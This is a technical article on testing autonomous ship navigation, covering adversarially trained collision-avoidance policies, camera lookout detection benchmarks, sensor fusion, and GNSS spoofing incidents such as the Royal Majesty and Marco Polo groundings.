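With *e* = 0.21 and *c* = 0.783, this gives about 95 per cent. A policy that broke the rule every time it applied would still score 79 per cent. A developer could raise the score by adding empty sea to the test, so an assessor should ask for *e* and *c* separately.

On adversarial encounters, the ordinary policies complied in little more than a third of the runs where a rule applied, and the search-trained policies in almost three-quarters. On random encounters, compliance where a rule applied rose from 78 to about 90 per cent, but the search-trained policies also got into encounters where a rule applied more often. As a result, they broke a rule in 340 to 370 of every 10,000 runs, against 430 for the ordinary policies. That difference is smaller than the usual variation between seeds.

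The policy's own steering affects how often a rule applies. If own ship turns away ten minutes before it would collide, the encounter never reaches the seven-minute horizon and the stricter score excludes the run, even though the COLREGs call for such early action. The score would also exclude runs in which a policy strayed far off its route to avoid all traffic. A tester would need the passing distance and arrival time of every run to tell the two kinds of run apart.

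In random encounters where a rule applied, compliance had a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points across the ten ordinary policies, which differed only in their random seeds. A ship carries one trained network, so the approval test has to use that network, not the average of ten.

### The cost in completed voyages

The ordinary policies reached the goal in 75.1 per cent of runs on random encounters, while the search-trained policies reached it in only 44.3 to 46.7 per cent. All the policies reached it in 26 to 31 per cent of runs on adversarial encounters. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal. Their example tracks show the search-trained policy making larger avoiding manoeuvres in crossings and overtaking.

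Part of the drop in performance may come from the time limit. A simulated voyage lasts 20 minutes, and the goal is typically about 10 kilometres away. At 10 metres per second, the fastest speed that carries no reward penalty, own ship can cover 12 kilometres, so a detour that adds much more than 2 kilometres makes it late. The published results do not separate late arrivals after a wide turn, which would hardly matter at sea, from runs that ended because the ships came too close, which would be safety failures.

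The comparison also puts the search-trained policies at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the training settings over 90 runs to get the best ordinary policy, then used the same settings for the others. With separate tuning, the search-trained policies might reach their destination more often. Until someone shows that they do, a shipowner would have good reason to reject them, and a developer would be tempted to lower the penalty for breaking rules until the ship arrived more often.

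### Does more training remove a weakness or move it?

The improvement on random encounters suggests that the search-trained policies learned more than how to survive particular attacks. Memorisation can explain little of their adversarial score, because only about one in thirty of the adversarial test encounters came from a given policy's own training run.

The adversarial test was still easier than it could have been. Its encounters came from every stage of training, and some had defeated early policies that could barely steer. The study reports no new search against the finished policies. Sitorus and colleagues' retrained adversary, described in the previous section, shows how much old attacks can understate a changed system's weakness. The figure of 72 to 73 per cent is therefore probably too optimistic an estimate of how these policies would perform against a new search.

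Research on the board game Go gives a stronger warning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Over nine rounds, they trained an adversary to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to beat the adversary. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had practised against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train that version, beat it in 81 per cent of their games. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on a ring-shaped group of stones that amateurs can easily learn to handle, and KataGo's training had protected it against only some of these variations.

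Results for cars are similar. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), driving policies often did well against the kind of attack they had trained on but did worse against unfamiliar ones, although a more varied adversary narrowed the gap.

The comparison with Go is limited because other ships do not normally try to cause a collision. But a compliance score does not distinguish failures against ships behaving strangely from failures against ordinary ships, so a tester would still have to sort them as the previous section suggests.

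*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a study of learned policies in general, supports running a new search for attacks on each policy, because the attack settings that worked best against one defended policy did not carry over to others. Ranking policies by their average score over many attacks also favoured one with catastrophic failures. The study recommends averaging only the worst results, for example the worst tenth, when rare failures are unacceptable. For a ship, that would mean attacking the finished policy with several search methods and reporting its performance against the most successful one.

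### From the simulator to a 17-ton vessel

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation and then used it to steer a real vessel without further training. The policy receives a short history of the vessel's movements and an overhead picture built from charts, radar and AIS. It chooses one of 18 headings, after a separate geometric check has removed any that would soon lead to a collision. Conventional controllers work the engines and steering.

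A policy can learn to depend on inaccurate details of its simulator. To prevent this, the researchers added small errors to the simulated sensors and commands, and gave each training run a different current. The current's main direction and peak strength stayed fixed during a run, while its speed fluctuated between 80 and 100 per cent of the peak, with a small random disturbance added. Varying the simulator in this way is called domain randomisation, and the hope is that conditions at sea will fall within the range the policy has trained in.

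In simulation, the vessel reached its goal without a collision in 93 per cent of runs along a coastline and 90 per cent of runs into a port. A version whose reward included the COLREGs did so in 83 and 77 per cent, respectively. Cui and colleagues ran only 30 tests per map, ten for each of three seeds. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the coastline results are roughly 78 to 99 per cent for the first version and 65 to 94 per cent for the COLREGs version, so the difference could be due to chance.

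The real vessel weighs 17 tons and has twin jet engines. It ran at a fixed 10 knots with a qualified operator in the cabin, who could switch to manual control at any time. The coastlines and fixed obstacles were virtual, copied from the simulator's maps, while AIS supplied the positions of real ships nearby. The paper describes the full system's tracks as smooth and free of collisions. The vessel weaved rapidly from side to side when the policy was trained without domain randomisation, and it steered erratically and collided with obstacles when the policy lacked the history of recent movements.

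The paper does not report how many trials were run, how many real ships came near, or whether the operator had to take over. The published tracks cover two scenarios for each of the three versions. If the full system made one successful run in each scenario, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate would be 78 per cent. Twenty successes in a row would lower that limit only to 14 per cent.

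These few trials can show that the transfer is possible on this vessel, and the failures of the reduced versions are also informative. But the trials give no usable estimate of how often the full system would fail, and they are weak evidence about a 135-metre container ship, which turns and stops very differently from a small jet-driven craft.

### Rules missing from the reward

Training does not teach a policy to follow a rule that its reward leaves out, unless following the rule happens to earn reward in another way. The reward terms that Cui and colleagues list for Sim2Sea cover progress, arrival, time, collisions and closeness to obstacles. Success in their simulations means arriving without a collision, so a vessel that turned to port in a head-on encounter, against Rule 14, could still succeed.

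Müller and colleagues adapted their traffic rules from *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) but left out the stand-on duty, which that paper includes. Their policy is therefore not penalized for breaking Rule 17 when it turns for a vessel that should be giving way, even though that turn could confuse the other crew.

The thresholds also leave out some good seamanship. In the 16-minute crossing from the first section, the encoded duty would begin only about six minutes before impact, when the ships are 2.1 miles apart, so a policy could hold its course for the first ten minutes without breaking any encoded rule. If it turned at the start by the minimum of 20 degrees, the ships would pass 0.98 miles apart. That just meets the study's limit of 1.8 kilometres (0.97 miles), but it is half the distance that the Nautical Institute recommends in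 the open sea. A policy can therefore score perfectly and still steer in a way that a captain would not accept, a problem engineers call reward misspecification.

One way to reduce the problem is to leave the collision rules out of the training. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, trained small robot boats to search for swimmers but wrote the COLREGs behaviour by hand. Each boat picks the course and speed with the highest weighted total of scores from the learned and hand-written parts. Engineers can read and change the hand-written part without retraining the learned one. But somebody still has to set the weights, and the researchers acknowledge that if the rescue goal is weighted heavily, a boat could choose an action that leads to a collision.

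### Several ships, and ships that break the rules

With two other ships nearby, own ship may have to hold its course for one and turn for the other, as in the test encounter in the previous section. Müller and colleagues used only one other vessel because such conflicts are easy to construct and force own ship to break at least one of the encoded rules. The difficulty comes partly from the COLREGs, which give rules for pairs of vessels and do not explicitly address encounters between more than two, as *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out.

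An officer can judge which ship is the greater threat and, under Rule 2, depart from the other rules if necessary. A policy trained with a fixed penalty for each broken rule will tend towards the violation with the smaller penalty, which may not be the safer one. Adding more ships to the simulator would not solve this unless the designers also decided which duty should take priority. Sim2Sea does not test this because its three moving obstacles follow fixed loops, do not react to other vessels and have no duties.

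Training only against ships that follow the rules leaves another gap. In Müller and colleagues' simulator, the other ship always turns to starboard in a head-on encounter, so the policy can learn to rely on that turn and make a smaller one itself. If a real ship turns to port instead, the policy is in a situation it wasn't trained for, and both ships have little room. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* also trains its policy only on cases in which own ship must give way. Neither policy was trained on the last part of Rule 17, in which the stand-on vessel has to act because the other has failed to.

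A developer could let the search program break the rules as well, but it would first have to discard encounters that no ship could escape. Otherwise the policy would be penalized whatever it did.

### A hull that responds differently

The way the simulated hull responds teaches a policy when to turn. In the worked crossing, a turn of 55 degrees six minutes before impact gives a passing distance of 0.98 miles if the ship changes course at once. If the real ship takes a minute longer to come round than the simulated one, the distance shrinks to 0.82 miles, which breaks the study's limit even though the manoeuvre met it in simulation.

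Field tests have exposed errors of this kind. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (2025), a small vessel overshot when turning on the spot, and had much more trouble with this manoeuvre on the water than in simulation. The researchers traced the problem to differences between the real and simulated actuators, the devices that drive and steer the vessel. Gonzalez and colleagues tested their boats on a river, where currents missing from their model could push the boats into each other.

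Domain randomisation helps only with the quantities that engineers think to vary. Randomising the current, for example, does not prepare a policy for a slow rudder. Another method is to measure the real vessel first. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) adjusted a simulator until it reproduced recorded tracks of a vessel, trained policies in it, and tested them on a river. The tests covered path following and position holding, but not collision avoidance. A cargo ship would need measurements at several loads and speeds, because a full ship turns and stops differently from an empty one.

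## Camera lookouts in fog, glare and rarely seen waters

The steering policies in the previous section received the other ship's position from a simulator or from AIS. A small boat may carry no AIS and return only a weak radar echo, so a camera may be the only sensor likely to find it. In 2023, Germany's maritime agency, BSH, surveyed 26 camera systems for ships and found that 15 included learned object detection (Schmid, Portier and Herrmann, *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*). Under IMO's standard for night-vision equipment on high-speed craft, crews should be able to detect unlit boats, floating logs, oil drums, containers and whales. When Schmid and colleagues wrote, no regulation covered the learned parts of the camera systems.

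### From pixels to a track

For each object in an image, a neural network returns a box, a class such as "vessel" or "buoy", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software discards boxes with low scores, and a tracker links the rest from one image to the next. The horizontal position of the box, combined with the ship's heading, gives the object's bearing.

Range is harder because a single camera does not measure distance. One method uses the angle α between the horizontal and the point where the object meets the water. For a camera at height *h* above a flat sea,

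$$R = \frac{h}{\tan\alpha}.$$

If the camera is 30 metres up, a boat 3.4 nautical miles away lies only 0.27 degrees below the horizontal. If the ship's measured pitch is off by a tenth of a degree, the distance calculated from that angle could be as low as 2.5 nautical miles or as high as 5.4. Designers therefore often use radar or lidar (a laser scanner) to measure the range.

Small boats also cover very few pixels. In *Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements*, a report from the Finnish research institute VTT, Jokela and Kauvo (2023) propose a resolution of at least 70 pixels per horizontal degree and detection of a boat 10 metres long and 2 metres high at 3.4 miles. At the minimum resolution, that boat would cover about 6 by 1 pixels, even seen from the side. The smallest detection in their own tests was 7 by 11 pixels, so meeting the small-boat requirement would probably take a much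 sharper camera or a zoom lens, which narrows the view.

Detection networks shrink an image in stages to recognise larger patterns, and this can erase a distant boat. The early stages keep the detail, but waves, bright reflections, rain and fog easily disturb them, as *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) explains. The network can then confuse boats with whitecaps. At night, lights on shore can hide a ship's navigation lights. Ice and half-submerged containers sit low in the water, and waves sometimes cover them. Thermal cameras work in the dark, but an object at nearly the same temperature as the water is hard to see.

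Detectors can also raise false alarms. *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) confirmed that they mistake reflections on the water for obstacles. If a ship slows down for each false alarm, the detector becomes useless for autonomous navigation, according to *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022).

### Day, night and unfamiliar water

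Researchers compare detection methods in annual competitions at the Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi). *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which teams combined colour, thermal and lidar data from the dataset published in *MULTIAQUA* (Muhovič and Perš, 2025). Each program labelled every pixel as water, sky, static obstacle or moving obstacle. The score in the table is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the program's label and the correct label overlap, divided by the total area that either covers.

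| System | Moving obstacles by day (IoU, %) | Moving obstacles at night (IoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference | 70.1 | 37.0 |
| First place | 78.8 | 35.4 |
| Second place | 70.3 | 7.4 |
| Third place | 60.7 | 13.5 |

By day, the second-place system matched the reference, but at night it scored only a fifth as much. A buyer who saw only the daytime results could not have told the two apart. Teams in the competition had the correct labels for the daytime images but not for the night ones, which may partly explain the drop. IoU also does not distinguish a missed boat from a badly outlined one.

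Unfamiliar water causes a different kind of error. Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023) published *LaRS*, a set of 4,006 labelled images of lakes, rivers and seas that MaCVi still uses. They trained the same network, KNet, on different image collections and tested each version on LaRS. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

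| Training images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MaSTr1325 (sea scenes only) | 69.9% | 28.2% |
| MaSTr1478 (the same plus 153 inland images with strong reflections) | 67.0% | 52.1% |
| LaRS | 80.4% | 67.6% |

The network trained only on sea scenes still found most obstacles in the mixed test set, but it produced about 2.5 false alarms for every correct detection. Adding 153 images to its training set nearly doubled its precision. LaRS also has more training images than the older collections, but the improvement from just 153 images suggests that variety matters as well as quantity.

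Night, rain, dirty lenses and strong reflections hurt the networks' performance most on LaRS, while they did comparatively well in fog and sun glitter. The fog result is less reassuring because people labelled the obstacles by looking at the images. A boat that fog hid completely would have no label, so missing it would not lower a network's score. Measuring a lookout's performance in fog requires a separate record of where the boats were. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) used such a record, from a satellite receiver aboard the tracked boat.

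Žust and colleagues made LaRS deliberately difficult by including images on which an earlier network had failed, so these percentages are not failure rates for an ordinary voyage. Still, progress on detecting moving obstacles has been limited. In the 2026 competition for networks that run on a small onboard computer, the best entry found 69.7 per cent of moving obstacles with a precision of 62.6 per cent, and its combined score was slightly below that of the previous year's winner.

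### What average precision leaves out

Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

where *p*(*r*) is the precision when the threshold is set to give recall *r*. MaCVi calculates AP for ten overlap requirements, from an IoU of 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the results.

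In the 2026 thermal-camera competition, 63.4 per cent of the objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winner's AP was 0.487 averaged over ten overlap requirements but 0.827 at the loosest, so much of the shortfall came from imprecise boxes. An 8-by-18-pixel box that is two pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.6 and meets only three of the ten requirements, although the error in bearing is trivial.

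Detectors with similar AP can also differ in how dangerous their misses are. Suppose a test contains 800 large ships and 200 small boats, all labelled "vessel". One detector finds 90 per cent of each. Another finds every ship but only half of the boats. Both have a recall of 90 per cent and could have similar AP, but the second would be far more dangerous near a fishing fleet. The thermal competition had only two classes, vessels and navigational objects, so its score for vessels combined boats and ships.

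AP also doesn't measure speed. The winning program combined six networks and took two to three minutes per image, during which a ship at 15 knots covers at least half a mile. Its developer also trained it on the unlabelled test images, using the program's own predictions as labels. The competition allowed this, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the program would perform on images it has never processed.

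Averages over images also hide runs of misses. The reason a detector misses a boat in one image, such as low sun behind the boat, is usually still there in the next. If it missed the boat in 20 per cent of images at random, it would almost never miss it ten times in a row. An assessor should therefore count encounters in which the system found the boat too late, rather than images in which it missed the boat. Schmid and colleagues leave the acceptable threshold for AP or IoU to future discussion at IMO.

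### How much time a detection leaves

Jokela and Kauvo took most of their proposed detection ranges from IMO's radar standard. The table shows how long a ship at 15 knots would take to reach a stationary object at some of these ranges.

| Object | Range ahead | Time at 15 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 11 miles | 44 minutes |
| Small vessel, 4 metres high | 5 miles | 20 minutes |
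| Boat 10 metres long, 2 metres high | 3.4 miles | 13.6 minutes |
| Channel marker, 1 metre high | 2 miles | 8 minutes |
| Small boat detected late (example) | 1 mile | 4 minutes |

If the ship turned 30 degrees immediately, with four minutes left, it would pass the boat half a mile away, ignoring the time the turn takes. If the tracker and the officer first needed two minutes to confirm the detection, the same turn would take the ship past the boat a quarter of a mile away. In the 16-minute crossing, the ships were closing at 21 knots, so a camera that first detected the target at 1 mile would leave less than three minutes.

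The VTT ranges apply only in light winds and at least twilight brightness. The researchers recorded video in all the conditions they met, but tested detection only on clear-weather images. Their network detected one large ferry at 19 kilometres, with a confidence of 0.38, and another at 20 kilometres, with a confidence of 0.67. They concluded that current cameras and detection methods can meet the requirements within those limits of wind and light. The two detections are weak support for this, because both ferries were slightly closer than the required 20.4 kilometres, and detecting a large ferry doesn't show how well the system detects a 10-metre boat.

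ABB's *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* describes a clear-weather test in which the company's camera could detect a small pleasure craft at 6.8 kilometres, compared with the 5.8 kilometres ABB expected from a conventional lookout. That would give a ship at 15 knots about two more minutes to respond. The result comes from the camera's maker and does not extend to fog or rough water.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

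A system could compensate for some of these weaknesses if it could tell when an image was unlike its training data. The simplest signal is the confidence score, but it is useful only if calibrated, meaning that about 38 per cent of boxes with a score of 0.38 contain a real object. Engineers can check this on labelled images and rescale the network's outputs to correct any mismatch, but the correction may fail in new conditions. If fog lowers the scores of real boats below a threshold of 0.5, the system will discard those detections, as it would have discarded the ferry at 19 kilometres.

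Another method is to train several networks and measure how much their answers differ. Strong disagreement suggests an unfamiliar image, but networks that learned from the same images can also agree on the same mistake. A third method uses the list of numbers **z** by which a network represents an object just before classifying it. The Mahalanobis distance

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

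measures how far the object lies from the average **μ** of a known class, allowing for the usual spread **Σ**. An object far from every class is probably unfamiliar.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, tested a related method for a vessel intended to cross the Limfjord in Denmark autonomously. Their network sorts small images, each already cropped around one object, into seven classes, including buoys, kayaks and commercial vessels. It produces a number *f* for each class *k*. The method relies on an energy score, which with its sign reversed is

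$$S = \log\sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

A high *S* means the image looks familiar. Suppose a network with three classes outputs (8, 1, 0) for one image and (2, −5, −6) for another. The usual confidence score is 99.9 per cent for both, because it depends only on the differences between the outputs. But *S* is about 8 for the first and 2 for the second, so a threshold of 5 would flag the second as unfamiliar.

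During training, the researchers generated artificial outliers by sampling unlikely points at the edges of each known class, and trained the network to separate them from real examples. In use, the network processes each image ten times, with a random 10 per cent of its neurons switched off each time. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, measures how much the score varies.

| Method | Unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted | Familiar images flagged when 95% of unfamiliar ones are caught |
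|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.7% | 48.6% |
| With artificial outliers | 32.3% | 44.2% |
| With artificial outliers and ten dropout runs | 30.6% | 39.4% |

Suppose a ship meets 1,000 familiar objects and 10 unfamiliar ones. The best version would catch about seven of the unfamiliar objects and raise 50 false alarms if it were set to accept 95 per cent of familiar objects. If it were set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects instead, it would miss no more than one on average but raise nearly 400 false alarms.

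Performance at sea could well be worse, because the unfamiliar images came from general collections of textures, house numbers and scenes, which look much less like the training images than an unusual fishing boat would. The researchers also tried a change to the training method that had roughly halved errors on a standard collection of everyday images. On the ship images, the same change raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 32 to 89 per cent. A developer therefore cannot rely on published results from other kinds of images to show that a warning method will work on a ship.

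### Why a missed object raises no alarm

Becktor and colleagues' method can only assess objects that a detector has already found. If the detector misses a half-submerged container, the method has no cropped image to score and gives no warning. Work on road vehicles has the same gap, since *Detecting What Matters* (2025) says existing methods add a separate module that classifies objects after detection. Predicting when a vessel's motion will become abnormal, as *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) does, would not help either, because a ship heading straight for an undetected container is moving normally.

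The networks in the LaRS comparison above label every pixel as water, sky or obstacle. This avoids part of the problem, because they do not have to identify the type of obstacle. But Žust and colleagues found that networks often labelled buoys, swimmers and animals as water.

The system can check the camera against radar and alert the officer if, for example, radar tracks an echo at 2 miles where the camera detects nothing. It can also compare the image with the chart, since a camera that stops detecting charted buoys may have a dirty lens or be in fog. In another of the 2026 MaCVi competitions, programs had to find visible buoys and match them to chart markers. The winner found 69 per cent of the buoys, so one missing buoy would be weak evidence of a fault, but several in a row would justify slowing down. Such a check could have revealed the undetected fog in the MASS Code example.

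### Many hours and few targets

The chart check does not work in the open ocean, where there are no buoys, and training images from there are also scarce. The thermal images in the MaCVi competition came from German, British and Dutch waters, and Becktor and colleagues used images from Denmark, Singapore and general online collections. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (2024) found that collections with labelled pixels contain only a few hundred to a few thousand images. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022) reported that detectors handled common objects, such as people and boats, notably differently from specifically marine ones, and suggested that general-purpose training images were the cause.

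More sailing is a slow way to gather evidence about how often a system misses rare objects. At 25 images a second, one camera on a ten-day crossing records 21.6 million images, nearly all of empty water. These provide good evidence about false alarms from waves and glare, but almost no evidence about misses. By the rule of thumb given earlier, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than 5 per cent of drifting containers takes 60 independent encounters without a miss. If a ship passed one container within camera range each year, collecting those encounters would take 60 years, and somebody would have to know that each container was there.

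Trials on working ships have a similar bias towards busy water. Splash247's *AI watchkeeper put through paces in Mediterranean trial* reports that the classification society Lloyd's Register assessed Orca AI's system on a five-day, 828-nautical-mile voyage from Italy to Malta. According to KCCR's *Lloyds Register assesses AI navigation technology in live vessel trial*, the assessors made 98 observations covering 739 targets. They made 63 per cent of the observations in congested conditions, which leaves about 36 for all other conditions. The assessment relied on radar, AIS and human lookouts for comparison, so an object that all of them missed would not appear in the count.

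If testers put objects in the water themselves, they know where each one is and can count every miss. Boote's *Trials in the dark* reports that in March 2026, BSH planned night trials off Heligoland with unlit buoys. BSH and Germany's sea rescue service have also agreed to run tests with swimmers because, as marineforum reports, current systems cannot always distinguish a person from interference when the person covers only a few pixels. Repeating such trials far offshore, in swell and rain, would be expensive, but it would produce evidence that ordinary crossings cannot.

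### When several sensors fail together

Sensor fusion is the usual answer to these problems, and it helps. In the study with the satellite receiver aboard the boat, lidar was more accurate at short range, while a camera could follow the boat beyond lidar range. Radar can detect a steel ship through fog too thick for a camera, and a thermal camera can detect a warm engine in the dark.

Multiplying the sensors' failure rates understates how many boats the combined system misses when the same conditions affect every sensor. If a camera, a thermal camera and a radar each miss 10 per cent of boats independently, all three will miss only one boat in 1,000. But suppose that all three fail in 2 per cent of encounters, such as those with a low plastic boat in heavy rain and swell. The boat's weak radar echo is lost among echoes from the waves, rain blurs both cameras, and there is no AIS signal. The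 combined system then misses about 21 boats in 1,000, and a camera that performs better in clear weather would hardly change that figure.

Detection also depends on how a system combines its sensors. If two sensors each find 90 per cent of boats independently, accepting a detection from either raises the total to 99 per cent but adds their false alarms together. Requiring both to agree removes many false alarms but lowers the total to 81 per cent. A learned fusion network makes this trade-off implicitly, and the night results in the MaCVi competition show that it can do so badly even with the right sensors, since all three teams had thermal and lidar data as well as colour images. Muhovič and Perš developed training methods to keep such networks reliable in near-total darkness.

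An assessor should therefore ask how often all the sensors missed the same object, and in what conditions, instead of accepting a separate miss rate for each. Some shared failures also come from errors in the ship's own position or heading data, which the system uses to match camera detections with AIS messages. These errors can make the system place one vessel in two locations or match a boat with another vessel's AIS signal.

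## Ships that trusted a false position

A false position is harder to recognise than an unfamiliar image, because a latitude that is wrong by a mile looks like any other latitude. A system can find the error only by comparing the position with a source that does not have the same error. The best-documented case of a ship that failed to make this comparison dates from 1995 and involved no machine learning.

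### Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship west for about 34 hours. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million.

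The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains why the change went unnoticed. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It had a connection for a louder alarm, but the installer had not used it. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark because its designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions.

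The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so the two positions drifted together and the alarm did not sound. The officers' hourly fixes on the paper chart did not reveal the error either, because the officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver.

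The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, but the autopilot could not compare the two receivers. The chief officer testified that he had compared them about five hours before the grounding and found a difference of only a mile. That is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The alarm on the echo sounder, which measures depth, was set to zero instead of the usual 3 metres. At the usual setting, it might have warned the officers 40 minutes before the grounding.

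The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, as well as poor training and design. Its design recommendations included several independent position receivers and an alarm that sounds when their positions differ. The GPS receiver, the autopilot and the paper chart on the bridge had all shown the same position, but all three positions came from one source.

### Marco Polo, 2023

An accident 28 years later showed that louder alarms would not have been enough. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) describes a ferry that grounded twice in one night after a software fault changed the date in its GPS receiver to March 2004. The chart display rejected the receiver's positions and switched to dead reckoning. This time several alarms sounded, and the officers acknowledged them but did not restore the position.

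The ferry had a second GPS receiver that worked throughout and supplied the AIS transmitter, so people ashore could see the ferry's true track while the chart display on board was wrong. The radar image was also correct, and a recording shows the ferry passing on the wrong side of an island. The echo sounder was off. After the second grounding, the chart display showed the ship drifting in water 30 metres deep, and the master realised the error only when the rescue centre asked him to check a paper chart.

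The owner has since installed two new receivers, with automatic switching if one fails. That protects the ship against a broken cable or a date fault, but not against false satellite signals, because both receivers would pick them up.

### Jamming, spoofing and false AIS tracks

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so a receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates those signals, so the receiver calculates a false position. The two often occur together. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that jamming first makes receivers lose the true satellites, and they then search for new signals and lock on to the stronger false ones. A position that returns after an outage may therefore be more dangerous than no position.

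AIS spreads the error to other ships, because each vessel broadcasts the position from its own satellite receiver. A ship with a spoofed receiver appears in the wrong place on every AIS display nearby, even though nobody has interfered with AIS itself. AIS messages also carry no proof of who sent them, so someone with a transmitter can broadcast a position for a ship that doesn't exist.

Interference on this scale is now common near conflicts. In *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, Hunt (2026) reports that the shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 disrupted ships in and around the Persian Gulf on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. Some appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted only 655 affected vessels over a longer period, so the two firms must be using different methods. RNTF, a foundation that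 campaigns for backups to GPS, describes a worldwide study by Georgia Tech in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

Ships also report false positions far from any war. On 29 January 2026, at least seven ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach broadcast sudden jumps in position, and one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) quotes harbour committee minutes that give a GPS testing event as the likely cause. Visibility was good, and all the ships reached port safely.

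Software can reject data showing a merchant ship doing 100 knots, but a displacement of a few hundred metres is harder to spot. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that a maritime security centre observed position offsets in the region, though it does not give their size.

### What is established about the 2025 accidents

On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea. Its AIS track contained large jumps and at one point placed the ship some 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, 2025, *Spoofing grounding*). The tracking company Windward concluded that spoofing had probably caused the grounding (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Two days later, another tracking company, Pole Star Global, agreed. It called the cause jamming, but the fake signals it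 described are spoofing (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*).

These conclusions come from companies that analyse tracking data, not from accident investigators. The ship's operator had not publicly confirmed them when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. In Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, a maritime security researcher later presented spoofing as the established cause and wrote that it had disoriented the crew.

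The AIS track is good evidence that the ship's transmitter was receiving false positions. It does not show which position the officers were using, and on Marco Polo the AIS transmitter and the chart display used different receivers. A jump of 80 kilometres inland is too obvious to mislead an officer for long, though it could leave the officers without a usable position close to a shoal. Spoofing is a plausible cause of the grounding, but confirming it would require the ship's recordings of its radar, chart display and bridge conversation.

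The evidence for interference is weaker in the second case. On 17 June 2025, the oil tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire near the Strait of Hormuz. El Dahan and Jacobsen (2025) reported in *Two Oil Tankers Collide and Catch Fire Near Strait of Hormuz* that interference had surged in the area after Iran and Israel began exchanging missiles. But Reuters' *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* reported that the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates, citing preliminary information, said one vessel had probably misjudged its navigation. The ministry did not link the collision to interference.

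Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, also called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, and the security firm Ambrey said the cause was not security-related (DW). Neither statement rules out interference, because a crew can misjudge an encounter when AIS shows the other ship in the wrong place. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to satellite interference. If he means this collision, he disagrees with the ministry's preliminary view. The collision between Front Eagle and Adalynn is therefore weak evidence that spoofing causes collisions.

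### From a false position to a wrong manoeuvre

Radar measures the distance and direction from own ship to other ships, so it does not need a satellite position. The effect of a false position on a collision-avoidance system depends on which calculations use radar and which use GNSS or AIS.

| Fault | Own ship on the chart | Other ships on radar | Other ships on AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own GNSS jammed | Missing or estimated | Correct relative to own ship | Range and bearing unavailable or estimated |
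| Own GNSS spoofed | Displaced | Correct relative to own ship, but misplaced on the chart | Wrong range and bearing |
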